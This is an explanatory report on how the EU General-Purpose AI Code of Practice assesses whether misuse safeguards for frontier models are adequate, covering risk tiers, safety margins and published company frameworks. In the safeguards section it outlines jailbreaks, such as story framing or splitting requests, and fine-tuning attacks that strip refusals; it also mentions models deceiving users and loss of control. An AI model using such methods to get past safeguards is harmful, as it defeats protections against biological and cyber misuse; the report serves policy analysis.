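# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice judges whether misuse safeguards are adequate

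## The AI Act, the Code and the safeguards in question

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. A provider is the company or person that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

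Every provider of a general-purpose model has transparency and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the failure or misuse of such a model could cause large-scale harm. Much of what follows is about people using a model to prepare a biological attack or a cyber-attack, and about the safeguards meant to prevent this.

### What the Act requires

The further duties are in Article 55 of the Act. Its first paragraph requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (hereafter a "systemic-risk model") to:

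- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, where testers attack the model as a hostile user would;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
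- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Safeguards against misuse fall mainly under the second duty, which requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how far. The cybersecurity duty at least includes the word "adequate". Recital 114, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, adds that providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, through internal or independent external testing where appropriate, and should continuously assess and mitigate its risks.

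Whether a model comes under these duties depends on its capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are hard to establish in advance, so the Act also uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary steps of computer arithmetic). The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the AI Office without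 delay.

This threshold is a rough filter. The experts who drafted the rules discussed below assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Their examples, from mid-2025, were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a statement that the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces with its *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. They wrote the rules for a few large firms at the frontier, and duties that are reasonable for those firms may be heavy for the maker of a much less advanced model.

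### The Code and its legal standing

The Act sets out these four duties in only a few lines, which gives a provider little to work from. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which should "contribute to the proper application" of the Act. A code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the measures and procedures for managing them, in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. It should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, with key performance indicators "as appropriate". Participants should report regularly on the measures they have taken "and their outcomes". The Act's drafters evidently wanted reports to cover results as well as procedures, though they left open whether anyone would quantify those results.

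The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter (hereafter "the Code"), is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the three chapters. The Commission counted over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and Member States, and more than 1,600 written submissions over three rounds of consultation. Nine of the experts were responsible for the Code: the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. They have acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in the drafting.

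The Code is voluntary. According to the Commission, it adds nothing to providers' obligations under the Act but offers one way to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states under Objective A that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's official web page for the Code, however, states that providers who sign "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code". The two statements are compatible only if "show" means offering evidence that the AI Office may still find insufficient.

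The Act supports that narrower reading. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the obligations that the standard covers. Codes create no such presumption, although a provider "may rely on" one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. So a provider could, in principle, follow every Measure of the Code and still be in breach of the Act.

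Amendments in 2026 made this plainer. The Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation left Article 55 unchanged but replaced paragraph 6 of Article 56. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, used to assess together whether a code was adequate. The Commission now makes that assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, in practice the Member States now advise on a judgement they used to share. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union.

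The legislators explained the removal in recital 41 of the amending act (Council of the EU, 2026). They reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". (For the right to rely on a code, the recital cites Article 54(2), apparently a slip for Article 55(2).) The Commission keeps a stronger power under Article 56(9), which allows it to lay down common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It has had no occasion to do so on that ground, because the Commission and the Board confirmed the Code as adequate in 2025.

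The text may also change. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission, and may issue guidance on its concepts in the meantime.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

A signatory is a provider that signs the Code and relies on it to show compliance. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This was down from some 26 first signatories in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Many signatories are small companies, and signing does not imply that a company has a systemic-risk model.

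Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations, but on misuse safeguards it is in the same position as Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories.

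A provider of a systemic-risk model must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. If it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, Article 55(2) requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define "adequate" here. The Commission will probably look at the Code when it judges an alternative, since the Code is the only detailed account of compliance it has already accepted, but a non-signatory can argue that a different method is adequate.

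The Commission promises signatories less administrative burden, more legal certainty and enforcement centred on whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Adherence became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect. Just before that date, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

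### Which risks arise through misuse

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four "specified systemic risks". Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must include all four among the risks it identifies for its model, along with any others it finds. Samwald and colleagues define the four as follows.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables such attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors to design, acquire or use these weapons. Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

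CBRN attacks and cyber offence are the clear cases of misuse, because someone who wants to do harm uses the model to do it. A well-meaning researcher could also cause a CBRN accident with a model's help, but that would not be misuse. Harmful manipulation can occur with or without misuse. A campaigner who has a model write deceptive messages for each of a million voters is misusing it. But a model could also deceive its users because of its own tendencies, even if no user intends harm. Loss of control is mostly outside the subject of this report, because the Code traces it to properties of the model, such as misalignment with human intent, self-replication and power-seeking.

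The Code also treats a weak safeguard as a possible source of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among such sources, along with the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model. Article 55 requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk as well as the risks, so a provider that assesses a model's dangerous knowledge must also assess how easily someone could access it.

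### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. The Code's wider term, "safety mitigation", also covers measures against a model's own bad tendencies. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, several of which directly address misuse. A provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor and filter what users type and what the model answers. It can open access in stages, starting with vetted users. It can also decline to publish the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that anyone else would need to run a copy.

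Suppose a provider offers a model through a chat service and wants to prevent it from helping with biological weapons. A user asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The model's training should lead it to decline. In case it does not, a smaller model (a classifier) reads the conversation as the answer is generated and estimates how likely it is to contain dangerous help. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the service cuts the answer off, and staff may then review the account. A low threshold catches more dangerous answers but also blocks vaccine researchers, whose questions can look much the same. The Code addresses this problem in its recitals, which encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

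Measure 5.1 names two ways people try to get past such safeguards. One is a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The user might present the request as part of a story, or split it into questions that look harmless one at a time. A jailbreak doesn't change the model itself and may require only an ordinary account.

A fine-tuning attack does change the model. The attacker trains it further, for instance on examples in which it answers dangerous questions willingly, until it no longer refuses. To do this, the attacker needs either the parameters or a service through which the provider lets customers train their own versions. The classifier in the example above runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can keep it in place when customers fine-tune the model through such a service, but someone who has downloaded the parameters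 can run the model without it. This is one reason Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take their release and distribution strategy into account when they choose safeguards.

### The Code's sequence

The Code makes these safeguards part of a cycle. Each signatory first writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, which includes its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Then, at least before it places a model on the market, it carries out the steps in Measure 1.2. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one using model evaluations and estimates of the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds or strengthens safeguards and starts again from identification. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Finally,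 it sends the AI Office a Model Report justifying that decision. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Framework to the safety policies that some developers already had, and the Model Report to the "model cards" that describe individual models.

A provider could take each of these steps carefully and still release a model whose safeguards a new jailbreak defeats a week later. Another could do the analysis badly and happen to have a safeguard that works. Does compliance with the Code depend on what the provider did or on what the safeguard achieves?

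## Acceptable risk: who sets the line and how

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify how far providers must mitigate systemic risks. The Code uses the word "acceptable", and under Commitment 4 each signatory defines that term in writing for its own models. By contrast, for AI systems such as software that sorts job applicants, the EU legislator and the Commission assessed the risks in the abstract and defined the risk levels themselves, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Even for those systems, the law gives no figure for how much risk may remain. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

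### Tiers and how the provider uses them

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to define systemic risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. Each tier corresponds to a certain level of risk from the model. The signatory must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, though it may add other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.

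For biological weapons, a simple scale might have three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives no more help than a search engine. In the middle tier, it helps a biology graduate through laboratory steps they could not otherwise complete, and in the highest it does the same for a complete novice. To make the tiers measurable, the provider needs a test and a score for each. If its model reaches the highest tier, the provider must add another, because otherwise the Framework would put that model and a far more dangerous successor in the same tier. Measure 1.1 also requires the Framework to outline the safeguards each tier would need and to estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

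The provider must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. For example, it might rule out release at the highest tier and allow it at the middle tier if certain safeguards are in place. It must then justify why using the tiers this way ensures that risks are acceptable. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the provider may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four specified systemic risks. Biological and cyber misuse are among those four, so they always need capability tiers.

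The argument for emphasizing capabilities predates the Code. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit harm directly. For example, a risk threshold might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. Anderljung was later one of the Code's vice-chairs. The Code requires capability tiers but does not require providers to derive them from a stated limit on harm.

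That omission makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Safeguards based on them are then not tied to a concrete scenario of harm. (Ziosi, too, was a vice-chair.) A score on a biology test shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not how often a determined user will get past the classifier. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

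Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so entirely in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" probability with "high" impact. Regulators of other hazards also accept qualitative methods. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed the rules for major-hazard industrial sites in seven Member States and found that Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents at all. When estimates are given only in words, outsiders cannot easily tell how much risk a provider has accepted. Two companies could both call a risk "moderate" while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

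The provider must also decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the Code gives no method for adding up risks as different as an epidemic and a power cut. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' existing frameworks often omit this step or leave it implicit. Measure 4.1 requires each identified risk to be acceptable as well as the total, so a provider cannot offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk.

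### The safety margin

When the provider applies its criteria, it must incorporate a safety margin, an allowance for the ways in which its assessment could be wrong or go out of date. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take account of uncertainty about the following:

- **The sources of the risk.** A model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when the provider connects it to new tools.
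- **The assessment.** Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls "under-elicitation". Earlier assessments of the same kind may also have proved inaccurate.
- **The safeguards.** People may circumvent or deactivate them, or the model itself may subvert them.

The requirement to allow for failing safeguards matters most for misuse. If a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous answers in tests on the day of release, the provider's risk calculation must still allow for a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. Under Appendix 3.5, a provider that has looked for qualified external evaluators but failed to appoint any must also take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

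The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, what unit to use or how to calculate it. A provider could set its capability threshold below the level it considers dangerous, or multiply its risk estimate by some factor. It could also require a second safeguard that would still work if the first failed. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in its memo *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code gave less detail than earlier drafts on what Frameworks should include and relied more on general principles, which left "a lack of clarity". Still, even a modest margin would change current practice, since Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often include none.

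### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, marketing or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also withhold the model from the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary.

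The rule's wording is "are determined to be acceptable" rather than "are acceptable", and the signatory makes that determination. A provider that applies its criteria carefully but reaches the wrong answer has probably not broken this rule, though it may have breached other Measures.

Under Commitment 5, signatories implement appropriate safety mitigations "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It refers back to Commitment 4 for the meaning of "acceptable". A safeguard is therefore adequate if it makes the risk acceptable, and the provider writes the criteria for acceptability. The same classifier, beaten by the same share of jailbreaks, could be adequate at a company with lenient criteria but inadequate at a stricter one.

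Measure 4.1(3) requires the provider to justify how its use of the criteria "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. This requirement makes sense only if there is a standard of acceptability beyond the criteria, which other people can use to judge them. If "acceptable" meant only "within the provider's own criteria", any criteria, however lax, would ensure it, and there would be nothing to justify. The AI Office can therefore read a provider's justification and reject it. But the Code doesn't state the independent standard, so an official who rejects a justification has to work one out from the purposes of the AI Act and defend it against a company that knows its model much better.

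The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) offered another defence of the arrangement. It accepted that providers decide how much risk to tolerate, but argued that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release because they must fix their criteria in advance. The Code only partly supports this argument. Under Measure 1.1, a provider may confirm its Framework as late as two weeks before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 1.3, it can revise the Framework later, as long as it records how and why in a changelog. It must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming either version, so the AI Office can see any change to the criteria.

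### Two providers, one model

An invented example shows how much depends on the provider's own choices. Its figures don't come from the Code or a real company.

Providers A and B have identical models with identical safeguards. The model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of help with biological weapons. Both companies have one tier that starts at 50 and another that starts at 80, so the model is in the lower tier. Both accept a model in that tier only if the risk stays within a limit while the safeguards are running. They measure that risk as the yearly probability that the model enables a biological attack with mass casualties, and they agree on the estimate. They multiply the estimate by a safety margin before comparing it with the limit.

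| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety margin | multiply by 3 | multiply by 10 |
| Probability with margin | 3 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Highest acceptable probability | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Verdict | acceptable | not acceptable |

Provider A may release the model. Provider B may not release it until better safeguards cut its estimate to a fifth of the current value, or 1 in 50,000. Adopting either B's margin or B's limit would have been enough to stop A. With B's margin, A's figure would have been 10 in 10,000, above its limit of 5 in 10,000, and with B's limit, its figure of 3 in 10,000 would have exceeded the limit of 2 in 10,000.

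The text gives the AI Office the most guidance on the safety margin. Provider A has to show that multiplying by three covers all the uncertainties listed in Measure 4.1. If A assumed that its classifier would stay as effective as it was at release, it has left out a required element, and the margin is inadequate whatever its size. The measure also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a factor of three is hard to defend if A's earlier estimates turned out to be six times too low. Other providers' practice matters too, because the Code defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practices, meaning those that providers accept as the best available. If most providers multiplied by ten, A would need a good reason for using less.

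The limit is harder to dispute because the Code does not define "acceptable" as a probability. Its definition of best practice covers processes, measures, methods and techniques, and a tolerance for mass casualties is not obviously any of these. Two recitals favour the stricter company. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and recital (i) requires every Measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Both are reasons to doubt a lenient limit, but neither shows where between 2 and 5 in 10,000 the line should fall. The AI Office could easily reject A's limit if A gave no reason for it. If A made a serious argument, for example by comparing the figure with the risk of such an attack without AI, a rejection would rest largely on the Office's own view of how much risk society should bear.

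If the Office found both justifications good enough, both companies would be following the Code, but B would be worse off for its caution. A could sell the product without breaking its commitment, while B would break its own by releasing the same product. A provider that expects this has a reason to write lenient criteria. The disagreement would also be much harder to see if the companies had described acceptable risk in words, with A accepting a "moderate" risk and B only a "low" one.

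### Acceptance by comparison

A provider can lighten its duties by comparing a new model with an older one. Appendix 2 of the Code calls the older one a "safe reference model". If the new model passes the comparison, it counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk.

A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication, or if it has been through the full assessment, the provider has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model (the Code assumes it does if it developed the model), and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. A model from before the Code can therefore become a safety benchmark without having been assessed as the Code requires. The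 provider must give positive reasons why a newly assessed model's risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to do so for an older model.

The new model must then meet three tests. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, though the provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. A model that matches the reference in capability but has a weaker classifier could fail the third test. But that test covers only known differences, and a provider that has tested the new safeguards only lightly may not know how they differ. Appendix 2.2 partly addresses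 this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information about the reference model and for measurement errors, but again does not specify how wide.

Copies of the Code differ on which benchmarks they require. The web versions by Alexander Zacherl (*Code of Practice*, 2025) and the Future of Life Institute require benchmarks that measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The official PDF requires only "relevant" benchmarks, which leaves the provider more choice. Zacherl, another of the Code's vice-chairs, tells readers to treat the PDF as authoritative wherever his version differs.

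A model that passes the comparison with an older model for a given risk must still meet the provider's acceptance criteria, and the provider must still send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the comparison. The exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny. The provider need not have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report. If the older model later loses its status as a reference, the provider has six months to find another reference model or take on the duties it had avoided.

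This route is of little use for a company's most capable new model, because the new model must not score materially higher than the old one. It suits smaller or cheaper models that are less capable than frontier models, since lighter duties are easier to justify for them.

European transport regulation also uses comparison to judge risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. They also warn that if each model has to be only about as safe as the last, total risk can creep upwards unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Appendix 2 does not rule this out. A model accepted by comparison can apparently become the next reference once it has completed the assessment process, so a series of immaterial increases in risk could add up to a material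 one.

### Should the firm set its own tolerance?

Norway's offshore oil and gas industry had a similar arrangement long before the Code. Its regulations require each operator to write its own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined this arrangement in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, using expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the probability-weighted value of their possible outcomes. They concluded that if a regulator uses acceptance criteria at all, the authorities should write them, because criteria written by industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

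The argument is probably stronger for AI misuse than for oil. An oil operator loses its own platform in an explosion, whereas a model provider earns revenue from releasing the model and most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who may never have used it. CSET noted in 2025 that almost no developers had defined their acceptable level of risk, and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution.

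Another objection is that even a well-informed and public-spirited company lacks the legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", although for now they advise companies to define their own. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a related criticism by the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that the Act equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness and so misses the institutional legitimacy that trust requires.

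In some industries, the authorities set the line. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one per billion flight hours on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Figures like these are hard to apply to AI misuse. Aviation engineers have long records of how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. A legal limit of 2 in 10,000 would mean little if a provider's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. This is a good reason to be wary of numerical risk limits for now, but a weaker reason to let providers decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could set common capability tiers, and the safeguards required at each,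 without estimating probabilities.

Aven and Vinnem (2004), also writing about Norwegian oil and gas, proposed replacing fixed acceptance criteria with cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. This is close to the British ALARP principle, which requires firms to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under such a rule, Provider A could not stop at 5 in 10,000 if a better classifier would reduce the risk further at reasonable cost. Measure 4.2 does not require that further reduction, although the Code's references to the state of the art may sometimes lead to the same result. The approach's weakness is that it relies on weighing costs against benefits, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to risks that are very uncertain and hard to quantify.

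Norway has not settled how to set acceptable risk either. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, from the country's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, describes a report that compared four regulatory approaches, including an improved version of the current system and one with more extensive requirements. The report tested them on four practical cases and found that each approach had advantages and disadvantages.

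The Code's drafters had less freedom than the Norwegian regulator because they could not add to the obligations in the Act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about systemic risk rather than resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. On that view, one would expect an open standard like the one in Measure 4.1.

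The range of acceptable answers could still narrow without new legislation. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. If common tiers or margins emerged from it, Provider A would find it harder to justify departing from them, though the providers would still have had a large part in choosing them. The AI Office could go further on its own by issuing guidance on the Act that sets common tiers for biological misuse or a minimum safety margin. Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the Code in accordance with such guidance, so officials would have a firmer basis for rejecting a provider's criteria.

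## The acceptance criteria that signatories have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published how they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agree on which biological capabilities are dangerous. All three companies are much vaguer about how well a safeguard must work. xAI is the only one of them to have set a numerical limit for its safeguards, and it dropped the limit in June 2026.

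### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework it keeps under the Code. It also serves as the company's framework under SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Daws reported that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how the document matches the Code, and the texts match closely. The document's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk follow Appendix 1.4 almost word for word, and it covers identification, analysis, acceptance and mitigation in the Code's order. It names OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the provider responsible for compliance.

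Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, now in version 3.4, is voluntary. The company uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post that introduced the current generation of the RSP, includes the EU's codes of practice among the requirements that the Compliance Framework addresses. According to Anthropic (2026), the Compliance Framework has a tiered system that covers the Code's four specified risks: cyber offence, CBRN threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation was not yet on the list when Anthropic announced the Compliance Framework in December 2025. The RSP is a good guide to how the company reasons about biological weapons, but the AI Office will judge Anthropic by the Framework it submits under the Code.

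xAI (2026) rewrote its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework around the Code, with effect from 30 June 2026. Microsoft is more open than most about how provisional these texts are. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company expects to revise the document significantly and describes it as a set of processes to which it can apply best practice as that matures.

Some companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have published similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frontier safety policies, including Meta's, Amazon's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

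Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their Framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Something missing from the public text may therefore still be in the version the AI Office receives.

### How the criteria compare

The table shows the three companies' current public texts. For Anthropic, it uses the RSP.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
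|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tiers | (1) Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use non-novel weapons. (2) Replaces the world-leading specialists needed for novel weapons. | (1) Little more than a search engine, or minor help for experts. (2) Meaningful help for novices to create known threats. (3) Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or completes the whole process without people. | Refers to tiers but does not define them |
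| Cyber tiers | None in the RSP; the Compliance Framework covers cyber offence | (1) Help with known methods of attack. (2) Removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from scaling up attacks. (3) Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people. | Refers to tiers but does not define them |
| Safeguards | Tier 1: classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, vetted access, red-teaming, bug bounties. Tier 2: protections at least as strong, for more kinds of use. | Measures suited to the model's capability; no list for each tier | Refusal training, system prompts and CBRN classifiers; for cyber, also filters and monitoring |
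| Test of sufficiency | A "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm (a recommendation to the industry) | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with safety margins | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with safety margins |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends; OpenAI Ireland's board oversees; no final decision-maker named | No one named |

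Anthropic's lower biological tier and OpenAI's Tier 2 cover nearly the same situation, in which someone with basic training uses a model to make an existing type of weapon. Their highest tiers differ more. OpenAI's Tier 3 covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. Anthropic's higher tier requires that the model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could complete the work from design to release. A model that greatly helped a competent virologist but could not replace a leading one might therefore reach OpenAI's highest tier without reaching Anthropic's.

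The companies also consider different levels of harm. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in Californian law. Anthropic's higher tier concerns weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. These thresholds define which harms each company assesses, but neither company's document gives a maximum acceptable probability for those harms.

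OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because a new model may be only slightly more helpful than last year's but still let people do much more than they could without AI. Anthropic similarly suggests, for its higher tier, comparing the model with a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires tiers to be measurable. OpenAI writes that it sets in advance the test results that would suggest a model has reached a new tier, but its public summary does not include them. The final finding is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Anthropic states in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider therefore could not use either document to work out a model's tier from its test scores.

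xAI's position on cyber-attacks changed within six months. In its framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) reported that outside assessments found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks. It relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse, though it also listed filters for queries about cyberterrorism. By June 2026, xAI wrote that frontier models can already meaningfully help attackers with reconnaissance, exploits and planning. It now describes refusal training, filters and monitoring as its safeguards against cyber-attacks, but has published no tier showing how much help is too much.

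### When a safeguard is good enough

OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. To decide, it considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are proportionate to the risk. This procedure does not define "acceptable", so nobody could use it to tell whether a classifier that fails against one jailbreak in a hundred is good enough.

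OpenAI is more specific about the safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Both practices address the under-elicitation that Measure 4.1 mentions, where testing underestimates a model's capabilities. The measure also requires an allowance for people circumventing the safeguards, but OpenAI's summary gives no example of that.

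xAI's current test is the same as OpenAI's, partly because the wording is the same. Two consecutive sentences on how the company weighs remaining risk are identical in the two documents. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which OpenAI goes on to define and xAI does not. Shared wording might be a sign that companies are converging on a common standard. Here it shows only that two companies can describe their decisions in the same sentences without revealing whether they would accept the same risk.

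Of the three, only Anthropic's text describes the result that safeguards should achieve. For its lower biological tier, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing its model would make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This probably requires a strong case that jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" bypass the safeguards.

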